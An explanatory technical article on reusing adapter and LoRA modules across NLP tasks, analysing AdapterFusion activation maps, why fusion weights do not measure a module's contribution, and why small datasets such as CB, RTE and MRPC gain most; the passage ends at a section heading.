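# Reusing Modules from Other Tasks in Language Models: Which Sources Help Which Targets, and Why Small Datasets Gain Most

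## Tasks, pretrained models and the modules that are passed between them

Module reuse in natural language processing means solving a new language task with the help of small sets of parameters trained for other tasks. It starts from a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned from a large amount of text. To adapt this network to one task, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, a researcher can leave the network unchanged and train a small add-on called a module. Someone with a new task and few labelled examples may do better by using modules from other tasks than by training on those examples alone. The gain depends on the pairing of the source task, for which the module was trained, with the target task, which is the new one. Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used BERT, a Google model from 2018 that is small by present standards.

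### Pretrained models and fine-tuning

BERT and nearly all language models since are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which updates each token's list with information from the other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each list separately. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and represents each token as 768 numbers. The larger has 24 layers and about 330 million parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts.

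Pretraining needs no human labels. BERT, for example, learned to fill in words hidden in books and Wikipedia articles. To fine-tune a pretrained model, a researcher adds a small output layer for the task and continues training on labelled examples, adjusting every weight. This works well, but each task needs its own full copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *LoRA* that a hundred fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, take up about 35 terabytes, while one shared copy with a hundred small modules takes up 354 gigabytes.

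The cheaper option is to freeze the pretrained weights, that is, to exclude them from training. Write Θ for the frozen weights, Φ for the module's parameters, D for the task's data and L for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such modules, gives the objective as

Φ* = argmin over Φ of L(D; Θ, Φ)

Only Φ varies. Every module therefore sits on exactly the same base, and that is what makes modules from different tasks combinable at all.

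### Adapters and LoRAs

The adapter came to text transformers with Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*. It is a tiny network inserted into each layer. It takes a token's list x, of length d, and projects it down to a shorter list of length m with a matrix D. It then applies a nonlinearity (commonly ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero), projects the result back up to length d with a matrix U, and adds the original x:

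h = x + U · ReLU(D · x)

The narrow middle is called the bottleneck. Training starts with U and D close to zero, so at first the adapter passes x through almost unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if the initial adapter changed x too much.

Including biases, one adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. With d = 768 and m = 48 that makes 74,544, or about 895,000 for one adapter in each of 12 layers. *SCALEARN* (Frohmann, Holtermann and colleagues, 2023) gives the same total for RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT with 125 million parameters, so the adapters are equal to 0.72% of the model's size. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in each layer, but much of the later work uses one. Adapters score slightly lower than full fine-tuning. On the nine English tasks of *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), adapters on the larger BERT averaged 80.0 and full fine-tuning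 averaged 80.4.

A LoRA changes the weight matrices instead of adding a step between them. For a frozen matrix W it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer computes with

W + sBA

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, so B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W. B starts at zero, so an untrained LoRA changes nothing. Frohmann and colleagues used rank 32 on two attention matrices in each layer of RoBERTa-base, with s = 2, which comes to 1.2 million parameters. Smaller ranks can be enough: Hu and colleagues' LoRA for the same model had 0.3 million and averaged 87.2 over eight GLUE tasks, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning.

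Adapters add steps to a model's computation. In Hu and colleagues' timings, they slowed a mid-sized GPT-2 model by 2% to 30%, most when it handled one short input at a time. A LoRA can avoid this delay, because one can add sBA to W before use and subtract it again to switch tasks. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) show in their survey *Modular Deep Learning* that both kinds of module add a learned term to the output of a frozen function. For a LoRA, (W + sBA)x = Wx + sBAx. An experimenter can therefore weaken either kind of module by multiplying its term by a fraction, or switch it off by multiplying by zero.

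### Three ways to share between tasks

**Sequential training** passes knowledge along in the model's weights. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, set out the standard recipe, which is to pretrain a model on unlabelled text, train it further on an intermediate task with plenty of labelled data, then fine-tune it on the target task. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites weights that earlier tasks need. Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterFusion*, report that sequential training does poorly beyond two tasks in a row. It also requires choosing the order of the tasks. With only two tasks, forgetting the intermediate one matters only if the model loses something that the target could have used, because the model is no longer evaluated on the intermediate task.

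Forgetting remains a problem in much larger models, but its severity varies. *MSSR* (2026) describes it as a frequent result of fine-tuning large language models on one task after another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) collects studies whose results range from a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to almost no change. One of these studies attributes the drop to a shift in which task the model infers it has been given, rather than to a loss of the old ability. In robot control, however, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that models trained on tasks in sequence forgot little. It attributes this to the combination of a large pretrained model, LoRA and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as reinforcement learning alone was not enough.

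**Joint multi-task training** trains one model on all the tasks at once, minimising a weighted sum of their losses, so the order of the tasks doesn't matter. It needs all the data in one place, and adding a task means training again from the start. The tasks also compete for the same weights, which researchers call interference, and a balance that suits a dataset of 400,000 examples may lead the model to overfit one of 2,000. Pfeiffer and colleagues compared adapters trained jointly on 16 tasks with adapters trained one task at a time. Even with a sampling scheme meant to keep the tasks in balance, joint training lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 58.9% to 53.3%, and raised it on RTE, a small inference dataset, from 71.0% to 77.6%.

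**Separate modules combined afterwards** involve two stages. First, each task gets its own module on the frozen base, so no task can damage another. Different people can train these modules at different times and pass them on without the training data, which matters when the data are private. The modules share nothing until the second stage combines them for the target task, for instance with a fusion layer, a trained attention layer that mixes their outputs. The mix usually includes a module trained on the target's own data.

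The main drawback of this arrangement is the extra computation. On RoBERTa-base, a fusion layer adds about 21 million parameters for each target task, more than twenty times the size of an adapter, although Frohmann and colleagues built far smaller mixers. The model must also run every module it combines, so computation grows with the number of modules.

### Natural language inference and the recurring datasets

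Natural language inference (NLI) is a frequent source task. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." A hypothesis for each label follows.

- Entailment (the hypothesis must be true): "There are animals outdoors."
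- Neutral (it might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction (it must be false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The third label depends on the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. Otherwise both could be true, with some dogs running while others sat on a couch. The annotators worked from photo captions, which made the assumption natural but kept the sentences short and concrete. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, widened the range to ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. Five of the ten appear in the training data.

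SNLI and MNLI are the largest datasets in the table below. Most of the others come from GLUE, while BoolQ and CB come from its harder successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

| Dataset | What the model decides | Text | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | photo captions | 550,000 |
| MNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | speech and writing in several genres | 393,000 |
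| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | the website Quora | 364,000 |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a passage | Google queries, Wikipedia | 9,400 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | linguistics books and articles | 8,500 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | news | 3,700 |
| RTE | entailment or not | news, Wikipedia | 2,500 |
| CB | entailment, neutral or contradiction, for a clause taken from the premise | news, fiction, conversation | 250 |

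Training set sizes differ slightly between studies. For example, Frohmann and colleagues set aside a tenth of each training set for validation, which leaves CB with 225 examples.

MNLI has more than 1,500 times as many examples as CB and is the same kind of task. Similarly, QQP is much larger than MRPC and is the same kind of task. If a module trained on MNLI helps on CB, the cause could be the amount of training data or the similarity of the tasks, and we cannot tell which from this pair alone. BoolQ and CoLA are useful here because they are fairly small and the table has no large dataset for the same kind of task as either.

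Scores on the small datasets also need careful interpretation. CB's development set, on which many studies report, has only 57 examples, so a single answer changes accuracy by almost two points. About 68% of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always predicts "paraphrase" scores 68%. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation instead of accuracy, and uninformed guessing scores 0 on it.

### Positive and negative transfer

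Transfer is positive when using a source raises the target score above what training on the target alone achieves, and negative when it lowers it. Phang and colleagues found both with BERT. Training on MNLI first raised the RTE score from 70.0 to 83.4 but lowered the CoLA score from 62.1 to 59.8. The size of the gain or loss depends on the baseline. In Pfeiffer and colleagues' experiments, the smaller BERT trained on RTE alone reached 65.4% with full fine-tuning and 71.0% with an adapter, so any method that borrows from other tasks will look 5.6 points better against the first baseline than against the second. Training on a few thousand examples can also go well or badly depending on the random starting point. Phang and colleagues ran each experiment on the small datasets 20 times and kept the run that did best on the validation set, which hides the bad runs both with and without a source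 task.

Researchers have used four kinds of evidence to study which sources help which targets. The one that takes the least compute is recording the activations, the weights between 0 and 1 that a fusion layer gives each module. These show which modules a trained mixture uses, but a module can have a high weight and still be replaceable. Removing or rescaling a module and measuring the score again tests whether the trained system depends on it, but not whether another module could have taken its place if training had gone differently. Controlled experiments can test this by changing the source or the amount of target data and training again. They take a lot of compute, and on small datasets they need many repeated runs before a difference means much. The fourth kind of evidence is prediction, the most demanding test of a general explanation, because researchers must name a good source for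 a new target before training on the pair. Even so, a predictor can succeed by relying on something as crude as dataset size, without explaining what the module contributes.

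## How a fusion layer weighs modules from other tasks

A fusion layer computes new module weights for each input, and the conclusions researchers draw from recorded activations depend on how it does so. The standard design is AdapterFusion, which Pfeiffer and colleagues built for adapters on the smaller BERT and tested on 16 English datasets. *Analysis of AdvFusion* (Esmaeili, Seddik and colleagues, 2025) applied the same equations to models that write and translate program code.

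### Two training stages

In the first stage, the researcher trains one adapter for each of N tasks, all on the same frozen model. Pfeiffer and colleagues gave each adapter a bottleneck of 48 numbers and trained it for up to 30 passes through its task's data.

The second stage freezes the pretrained model and all N adapters. It trains only a new set of parameters, Ψ, on the data of one target task m:

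Ψ_m = argmin over Ψ of L_m(D_m; Θ, Φ_1, …, Φ_N, Ψ)

The other symbols mean the same as in the objective for a single module, with a subscript for the task. Pfeiffer and colleagues ran this stage for at most ten passes through the data. Each target needs its own Ψ but can use the same adapters, so 16 targets require 16 sets of fusion parameters.

### Inside one layer

BERT's 12 transformer layers each get a fusion layer, placed after the feed-forward part, and it handles every token separately. Let x be the list of 768 numbers that the feed-forward part produces for one token. Every adapter receives x, and adapter n turns it into an output z_n of the same length. The fusion layer has three trainable matrices of 768 rows and 768 columns, called query (Q), key (K) and value (V). It computes

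score_n = (xᵀQ) · (z_nᵀK)

w_n = exp(score_n) / (exp(score_1) + … + exp(score_N))

o = w_1(z_1ᵀV) + … + w_N(z_NᵀV)

The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that a matrix can multiply it, and the dot in the first line multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The score is therefore high when the adapter's output, after K has transformed it, lines up with the token's own representation after Q has transformed that. The second line is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the activations. The third line is the weighted sum that the model passes on. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that treats all the modules alike.)

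Since x differs from token to token, the weights do too. A module can have a weight of 0.9 on one word and 0.1 on the next, or dominate in layer 3 and have little weight in layer 10. All modules share the fusion layer's parameters, Q, K and V, so the MNLI module can get a high weight only through its output. The much smaller mixers of Frohmann and colleagues instead have a few learned numbers for each source module, which stay the same for every input.

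Pfeiffer and colleagues start Q and K at random values, but they start V with ones on its diagonal and tiny random numbers (about 0.000001) everywhere else. Multiplying by a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere changes nothing, so at the start V passes each adapter's output through almost intact and the layer computes a plain weighted average. During training they also put an l2 penalty on V, an extra term in the loss based on the squares of the matrix entries, to keep V from adding modelling capacity. Without such a restraint, the fusion layer could learn part of the target task in V itself, and a gain in accuracy would be weaker evidence that the source modules helped. The current software library for adapters, documented in AdapterHub's *Adapter Configuration*, also has a version with no value matrix.

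Each target task needs about 21 million parameters for the three 768 × 768 matrices in each of 12 layers (3 × 768 × 768 × 12 = 21,233,664). This count does not depend on the number of modules, N, so a fusion layer over 50 modules is the same size as one over two.

That is a lot to train on a dataset as small as CB. *MerA* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested an even harder case, training BERT on only 10, 20 or 30 examples. Fusion did no better than a single adapter. Averaged over the three sizes, fusion scored 66.4% on MRPC and 40.6% on MNLI, while the single adapter scored 66.6% and 40.7%. The tie means little because both MRPC scores are below the 68% from always choosing the more common label, and both MNLI scores are only a little above the one-third expected from random guessing.

 

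### A worked example

Suppose the target is CB and the pool holds three modules, one trained on each of CB, MNLI and QQP. For one token in one layer, their scores are 1, 2 and 0.

| Module | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| own | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| MNLI | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| QQP | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. Only the differences between scores affect the weights. Scores of 6, 7 and 5 give the same weights, because adding 5 to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

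A module's weight also depends on the size of the pool. A module that scores 3 while all the others score 0 has a weight of 0.91 in a pool of three and 0.57 in a pool of 16. Someone comparing weights from two studies therefore has to check how many modules each pool contained.

### How researchers make an activation map

One pass over a development set produces a weight for every module, token and layer, which is too many to read individually. Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore average the weights over all the examples in each target task's development set, separately for each layer and source module. With 16 targets, 16 modules and 12 layers, this gives 3,072 averages, which they plot as one grid per layer, with targets as rows and modules as columns.

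Each row of a grid adds up to one, so an even split among the 16 modules would give each a weight of 1/16, or 0.0625. A mean weight of 0.2 is more than three times that. The mean also hides variation across tokens. A module with a mean of 0.5 may have that weight on every token, or a weight of 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. In the second case, the module does something quite specific.

Making such a map no longer takes special code. According to AdapterHub's *Adapter Activation and Composition*, the library returns the scores for each fusion layer if the user sets `output_adapter_fusion_attentions` to True when running the model.

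Using the map to identify useful sources assumes that a module's activation is high if its information is useful for the target task. Pfeiffer and colleagues state this assumption in the caption of their figure. The layer's arithmetic gives some reasons to doubt it.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

An adapter's output contains its own input, because the last step of an adapter adds x back. (This link is called a residual connection, and Pfeiffer and colleagues list its position among the design options they searched over.) So the output of adapter n has two parts,

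z_n = x + a_n

where a_n is the change that the adapter makes. If V is still close to its starting point, the output of the fusion layer is

o = w_1(x + a_1) + … + w_N(x + a_N) = x + w_1a_1 + … + w_Na_N

The weights add up to one, so the weighted copies of x add up to x. Module n contributes w_na_n, whose size depends as much on the change a_n as on the weight w_n. Here are the three modules again, with invented sizes for their changes.

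| Module | Weight | Size of its change to x | Weight × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| own | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| MNLI | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| QQP | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The target's own module changes the result more than three times as much as the MNLI module does, even though the MNLI module would look like the main source on an activation map.

As long as V leaves its input unchanged, adding x to each adapter's change before mixing gives the same result as mixing the changes and adding x once at the end. AdapterHub's residual_before setting, which is off by default, controls this order. Once training has altered V, the relevant sizes are those of the changes after V has transformed them.

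The shared x drops out of the weights too. Putting x + a_n into the formula for the score splits it into (xᵀQ) · (xᵀK), which is the same for every module, and (xᵀQ) · (a_nᵀK). Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights, so they depend only on the second term. A module that changes almost nothing has a second term close to zero, whatever task it comes from, but it can still get the highest weight if the other modules' second terms are negative. In the worked example, the shared part could be 2 and the three modules' second terms −1, 0 and −2, which gives the scores 1, 2 and 0. The MNLI module would then have a weight of 0.67 while changing almost nothing, and the target's own module would be applied at 24% of its strength. A high weight on a source can therefore mean that the target benefits from a weaker version of its own module's change.

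Even multiplying a module's weight by the size of its change doesn't fully measure the module's importance. Each change is a list of 768 numbers, so two large changes can cancel each other, and later layers may not use a large change while a small one determines the answer. Only altering the modules and measuring the score again can show how much each one matters.

Studies nevertheless often treat attention weights as contributions. In *AdvFusion*, Saberi, Fard and colleagues (2023) trained an adapter for each of six programming languages and then a fusion layer for summarising Ruby code. In most layers, more than 80% of the attention went to the Ruby adapter, and the researchers concluded that the model learned little from the other languages. In the follow-up, Esmaeili and colleagues explain that the group calculates these percentages by adding up the attention scores for each language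 in each layer, applying min–max normalisation, and converting the results to shares. This normalisation sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, which can exaggerate differences. If it runs across the six languages of one layer, nearly even weights of 0.20, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16, 0.15 and 0.15 become shares of 50%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%. Ruby may dominate, but the percentages alone don't show by how much, and they leave out the size of the change each adapter makes.

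### Weights that must sum to one

Softmax makes the modules' weights add up to one, so raising one weight lowers the others, even if the target task would do best with two modules at full strength. The layer also cannot switch all the modules off. Pfeiffer and colleagues write that fusion has an "implicit no-op option", meaning that it can ignore modules that do not help. This works for a target with a good module of its own, since that module can take nearly all the weight. But if every module in the pool makes the token's representation worse, the layer must still divide a total weight of one among them, and can at best favour the module that changes the representation least. When Frohmann and colleagues scaled adapters by hand, they found that the best weights often do not add up to one.

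### Target data used twice

In Pfeiffer and colleagues' experiments, the target is always one of the N tasks, so its own module is always in the pool. The target's training data are used to train both that module and the fusion layer that decides how much weight it gets. Because the target's module has already fitted these examples, it will usually do better on them than on new text, an advantage the source modules don't have. The fusion layer is therefore likely to give it more weight than its performance on new text justifies. People who combine statistical predictors commonly avoid this problem by fitting the weights on examples the predictors have not seen, but a target with a few hundred examples has few to spare.

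This bias makes a high weight on the target task's own module hard to interpret. A source module that gets a high weight does so despite the bias, but the arithmetic above shows that it may still contribute very little.

Saberi and colleagues tried to counter the fusion layer's tendency to favour the target's own module with AdvFusion, which trains the layer in two phases. In the first, they set the weights of the target language's adapter to zero so that the layer has to learn to use the other languages' adapters. In the second, they restore the adapter and continue training. The paper's equations also drop the zeroed adapter from the softmax, but its text describes only setting the weights to zero. An adapter that is zeroed but not dropped passes x through unchanged and can still receive weight. On code summarisation with small models of code, AdvFusion beat ordinary fusion by up to 1.7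 points of BLEU, a score for word overlap with a reference text.

AdvFusion's advantage only partly carried over to larger models. Esmaeili and colleagues tested CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder on three new tasks. AdvFusion beat ordinary fusion at generating code, but was worse overall at translating code between languages and often worse at writing commit messages, the short notes that describe a change to a program. At code generation and translation, simpler methods that mix no modules, such as a single adapter or a LoRA, often did better than either kind of fusion. So forcing a fusion layer to draw on other modules does not reliably help, and some of the weight that ordinary fusion gives the target task's own module may be justified.

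## What recorded activations show about large and small datasets

Most claims about module reuse are based on activation maps from Pfeiffer and colleagues' experiment with BERT, which used each of 16 datasets in turn as the target, with all 16 adapters in the pool. Five of the datasets test commonsense reasoning, five are NLI datasets, two cover the sentiment of film reviews, and two ask whether a pair of texts has the same meaning. The other two are BoolQ and Argument, which collects texts for or against positions on topics such as nuclear energy. The experiment measured accuracy on each dataset's development set.

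### The maps

For MNLI, QQP, HellaSwag, SciTail and Argument, the fusion layers tended to activate the target's own adapter most strongly at every depth. These targets gained almost nothing from fusion, and Pfeiffer and colleagues take this to confirm that a fusion layer uses other tasks' adapters only when they help.

Elsewhere, the MNLI and QQP adapters stood out. The MNLI adapter had high weights for BoolQ, SICK, CommonsenseQA (CSQA), SST-2, CB, MRPC and RTE, and the QQP adapter had high weights for SICK, IMDb, RTE, CB, MRPC and SST-2. Pfeiffer and colleagues concluded that targets with little data, such as CB, RTE and MRPC, tend to rely heavily on the adapters trained on the largest datasets.

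Layer 12, the last, looks different because its weights are spread over many adapters. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest a possible reason. The output of an adapter in layers 1 to 11 goes to another frozen BERT layer, so it has to stay in a form that layer can use. The output of an adapter in layer 12 goes straight to the small output layer for its task, which is trained together with the adapter. Each task's last adapter may therefore produce output in its own format, which would make the 16 outputs hard to compare. The researchers did not test this directly, but they mention preliminary results in which fusion improved when they left out the last layer's adapters.

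*MultiCQA* (Rücklé, Pfeiffer and Gurevych, 2020) shows the same spread in mixtures of adapters trained on question-and-answer forums from the Stack Exchange websites. It reports every average weight for one mixture of 17 adapters, where an even split would give each adapter 0.059. In layer 12, the last layer, 16 of the 17 weights lie between 0.046 and 0.064, while in layer 11 the largest weight is 0.21. A last-layer weight on a map is therefore very weak evidence of which source is useful.

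### Activations beside accuracy

The next table shows the maps alongside the scores. The rows keep Pfeiffer and colleagues' order, roughly from the largest training set to the smallest. The third column lists only the adapters they name when describing the maps.

| Target | Task | High weight on | Own adapter alone | Fusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | NLI | own | 84.32 | 84.28 | −0.04 |
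| QQP | same meaning | own | 90.59 | 90.71 | +0.12 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | MNLI, QQP | 91.85 | 92.20 | +0.35 |
| Winogrande | commonsense | none named | 61.09 | 60.23 | −0.86 |
| IMDb | sentiment | QQP | 93.85 | 93.82 | −0.03 |
| HellaSwag | commonsense | own | 38.11 | 37.98 | −0.13 |
| SocialIQA | commonsense | none named | 62.41 | 63.16 | +0.75 |
| CosmosQA | commonsense | none named | 60.01 | 60.65 | +0.64 |
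| SciTail | NLI, science texts | own | 93.90 | 94.04 | +0.14 |
| Argument | for, against or neither | own | 77.65 | 77.65 | 0.00 |
| CSQA | commonsense | MNLI | 58.91 | 59.73 | +0.82 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions | MNLI | 75.66 | 76.25 | +0.59 |
| MRPC | same meaning | MNLI, QQP | 85.16 | 90.29 | +5.13 |
| SICK | NLI | MNLI, QQP | 86.20 | 87.28 | +1.08 |
| RTE | NLI | MNLI, QQP | 71.04 | 76.82 | +5.78 |
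| CB | NLI | MNLI, QQP | 86.07 | 92.14 | +6.07 |
| Mean | | | 76.05 | 77.33 | +1.28 |

MRPC, RTE and CB account for 17.0 of the 20.4 points that the 16 targets gain in total. The other 13 gain 0.26 points on average. The gains above come from the paper's table because its text gives larger gains for RTE (6.5) and MRPC (5.64) than the table supports. The text also counts ten targets that improve by more than 0.3 points, but the table shows only nine.

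Sources often received high weight without much gain in the target's score. The MNLI adapter received notably high weight for seven other targets, whose gains ranged from 0.35 to 6.07 points. IMDb's fusion layer gave high weight to the QQP adapter, but the score did not change. This would be expected if a module can receive high weight when it has little effect, or when the target's own module could replace it. Winogrande's score fell by 0.86 points with fusion, well beyond the spread between runs (standard deviations of 0.11 for the single adapter and 0.31 for fusion), which also weakens the claim that fusion ignores adapters that don't help.

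### How firm the gains are

Fusion's 6.07-point gain over the single adapter on CB amounts to about 3.4 more correct answers per run. The reported accuracies match 241 and 258 correct answers out of 280, which would be five runs on 56 examples. The gain is large compared with the spread between runs, which was 3.87 points for the single adapter and 0.97 for fusion. But all five runs used the same questions, so repeating them only averages out the randomness of training. At 90% accuracy, the standard error from having only 56 examples is 4 points. The error in the difference is smaller because both systems answered the same questions, but a different set of 56 could still have given a noticeably different gain.

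Pfeiffer and colleagues repeated the comparison with RoBERTa-base, and the gains shrank. The mean rose from 80.83 to 81.41. CB gained 3.58 points, or two answers per run, and RTE gained 3.49. MRPC's large gain is the least secure of the three, because it was 5.13 points on BERT but only 0.93 on RoBERTa. Fusion also scored lower on MRPC with RoBERTa than with BERT (89.65 against 90.29), although RoBERTa is the better model on average.

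The RoBERTa results also include Houlsby and colleagues' adapter module, which has two adapters in each layer and so twice the parameters. Trained on RTE alone, a single such module reached 78.56, almost the same as fusion's 78.79. On BERT, the larger module did not help with RTE (69.67), so extra parameters cannot generally replace other tasks' modules. But part of a gain measured against one small adapter may come from having more parameters to train.

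RTE can also benefit from other tasks without a fusion layer. Joint training alone, which has no module weights to map, reached 77.61 on RTE, against 76.82 for fusion of separately trained adapters. It also scored higher on SICK (88.61 against 87.28) and BoolQ (78.76 against 76.25). The comparison isn't quite like for like, because joint training adjusted BERT's own weights as well as the adapters.

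Joint training lowered accuracy on MRPC from 85.16 to 81.86, even though the 16 tasks included QQP, a large dataset for a related task. Adding a fusion layer over the jointly trained adapters brought it back to 84.68, still below what MRPC's own adapter achieved alone. Fusion over the same adapters raised RTE to 79.96 and SICK to 90.43, the best scores on those datasets in the BERT experiment. The method of sharing between tasks can therefore matter as much as the choice of tasks.

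### Size and similarity

The maps suggest that small datasets benefit from large ones, but size and similarity are confounded. For each of the three targets that gained most, the pool included an adapter from a much larger dataset of the same kind (MNLI for RTE and CB, QQP for MRPC). SICK, the only other dataset with fewer than 5,000 training examples, is also an NLI dataset. Because every small target had a large related dataset, the experiment cannot show how a large but unrelated dataset would affect a small target.

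The NLI targets allow a partial test of the effect of size, because they differ in size but share a large related source dataset. On BERT, from the largest target to the smallest, SciTail gained 0.14 points, SICK 1.08, RTE 5.78 and CB 6.07. Smaller targets also gained more on RoBERTa, where the changes were −0.15, 0.36, 3.49 and 3.58. SciTail had little room to improve, since its own adapter already scored 93.9 on BERT. This cannot be the whole explanation, because SICK and CB started with almost the same score (86.20 and 86.07) and CB gained almost six times as much. However, these are only four datasets, and they also differ in their text and in how their examples were written.

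Holding size steady while varying similarity is harder. BoolQ and CSQA are the next smallest targets after the four with under 5,000 examples. They gained 0.59 and 0.82 points, with high weight on an adapter trained on MNLI, a rather different task. They may have gained little because MNLI is a poor match, or because about 9,000 examples are enough to train a good adapter without help. The maps are consistent with either explanation.

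The amount of training the fusion layer gets could by itself produce part of the pattern. An untrained layer that splits its weight evenly puts 15/16 of it (94%) on adapters from other tasks, and training has to shift these weights for the layer to favour the target's own adapter. Ten passes through CB's 250 examples give the layer 2,500 training examples, counting repeats, while ten passes through MNLI give it 3.9 million. This difference might explain why a small target's own adapter does not dominate, but it wouldn't explain why the MNLI and QQP adapters stand out from the other sources. Comparing maps from several random starts would help show how much of CB's row is learned.

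### A large share for the target's own module

A target with the smallest dataset does not always rely mainly on modules trained on larger ones. In Saberi and colleagues' study, Ruby had the smallest of the six training sets, with 24,927 examples against 251,820 for Python. Ruby's own adapter still dominated its fusion layer, although the normalised percentages may overstate by how much. When the researchers forced the fusion layer to learn from the other languages first, Go received 52.9% of the attention in the second layer and Python 56.2% in the fourth. PHP, with 241,241 examples, contributed less than the other languages. Saberi and colleagues conclude that a language's contribution to Ruby is unrelated to the size of its dataset.

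Ruby's 25,000 examples are few only compared with the other languages' datasets. In Pfeiffer and colleagues' experiment, targets with more than 10,000 examples, such as SciTail and Argument, also favoured their own adapters. So the two studies agree if the deciding factor is the amount of target data, rather than whether another module was trained on more.

Ruby, the smallest dataset, gained most from fusion, as CB did, even though Ruby's fusion layer put little weight on other languages. On CodeBERT, a BERT-like model trained on program code, ordinary fusion raised Ruby's BLEU score for code summaries from 14.12 to 15.38, compared with a single adapter trained on the task. For the five larger languages, the change was between −0.38 and +0.21. Ruby also gained most on the two other models in the study. The gain may have come from the small weight on other languages or from the fusion layer's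 own parameters, which also train on the target's data, and the activations do not show which.

Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, recorded an even more lopsided split. To make a classifier ignore personal attributes such as gender, they trained one adapter for the main task and a separate debiasing adapter for each attribute, then fusion layers to combine them. Averaged over the fusion layers, the task adapter's weight was close to 1 and the debiasing adapters' weights were just above 0.

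The debiasing worked, even though these weights implied that the debiasing adapters would have almost no effect. Kumar and colleagues measured this with an "attacker", a second classifier trained to predict the attribute from the model's internal representation. When the larger of their two BERT models predicted people's jobs from their biographies, the attacker identified gender with 67.8% balanced accuracy if the model had only the task adapter, and 58.9% with fusion (guessing gives 50%). Accuracy on the jobs stayed at about 84.8%. In hate speech detection, the attacker's score for identifying the author's racial group, which the researchers inferred from dialect, fell from 95.9% to 73.5%.

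The debiasing adapters may make changes so large that a tiny weight is enough. Or the fusion layer may do much of the debiasing itself, because Kumar and colleagues trained it on the debiasing objective as well as the main task. To find out, they would need to train the same layer without the debiasing adapters. Either way, the weights alone would have misled a reader about what the whole mixture does.

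### Attention over prompts

Asai, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *ATTEMPT*, mixed a different kind of module. A soft prompt is a string of trained vectors, here 100 of them, that goes in front of the input while the model stays frozen. Using T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, they trained six source prompts on MNLI, QQP, SST-2, a question-and-sentence matching task (QNLI) and two reading-comprehension datasets (SQuAD and ReCoRD). For each input, a small attention network weights these six and the target's own prompt. An earlier draft, *Attentional Mixtures of Soft Prompt Tuning for Parameter-efficient Multi-task Knowledge Sharing*, gives the formula

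P = P_target + a_1P_1 + … + a_6P_6 + a_7P_target

where the weights a_1 to a_7 add up to one. The target's prompt therefore always enters at full strength, plus whatever share the attention adds. The published map shows only the added share.

In this map, weight often went to similar tasks even when the target was large. SST-2 had high weight for Yelp, the other sentiment task, which has 100,000 customer reviews for training. QQP had high weight for PAWS-Wiki, which has 49,000 pairs of sentences to judge as paraphrases or not. QQP also had high weight for two less similar tasks: MultiRC (a reading-comprehension dataset) and WNLI (which depends on working out what a pronoun refers to). Asai and colleagues suggest that these tasks have something less obvious in common with paraphrasing.

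For RTE, the attention gave little weight to MNLI, the opposite of what Pfeiffer and colleagues found. Asai and colleagues think this is because they initialised the target prompts for RTE and similar tasks with the MNLI prompt, so the target's own prompt already contained MNLI's information and the attention could go elsewhere. The same applies to SciTail, another NLI task. Its prompt also started as a copy of MNLI's, and most of the weight fell on that prompt.

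Scores on PAWS-Wiki suggest how much a target can gain from a better starting point. A prompt trained from a random start reached 55.8% accuracy, barely above chance. SPoT, an earlier method that uses source prompts only to initialise the target's, reached 91.1%, and Asai and colleagues' mixture reached 92.1%. Initialisation alone was therefore enough for nearly all of the gain, and its effect doesn't appear in an attention map. The gain was large even though PAWS-Wiki has 49,000 examples, because training a prompt from a random start can fail even with plenty of data.

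For CB, accuracy in the earlier draft is 67.86% with the target's prompt alone and 78.57% with the mixture. The researchers tested on only half of the development set, 28 examples, so the gain of almost 11 points is a difference of three correct answers, 22 instead of 19.

### Whether the weights follow the target

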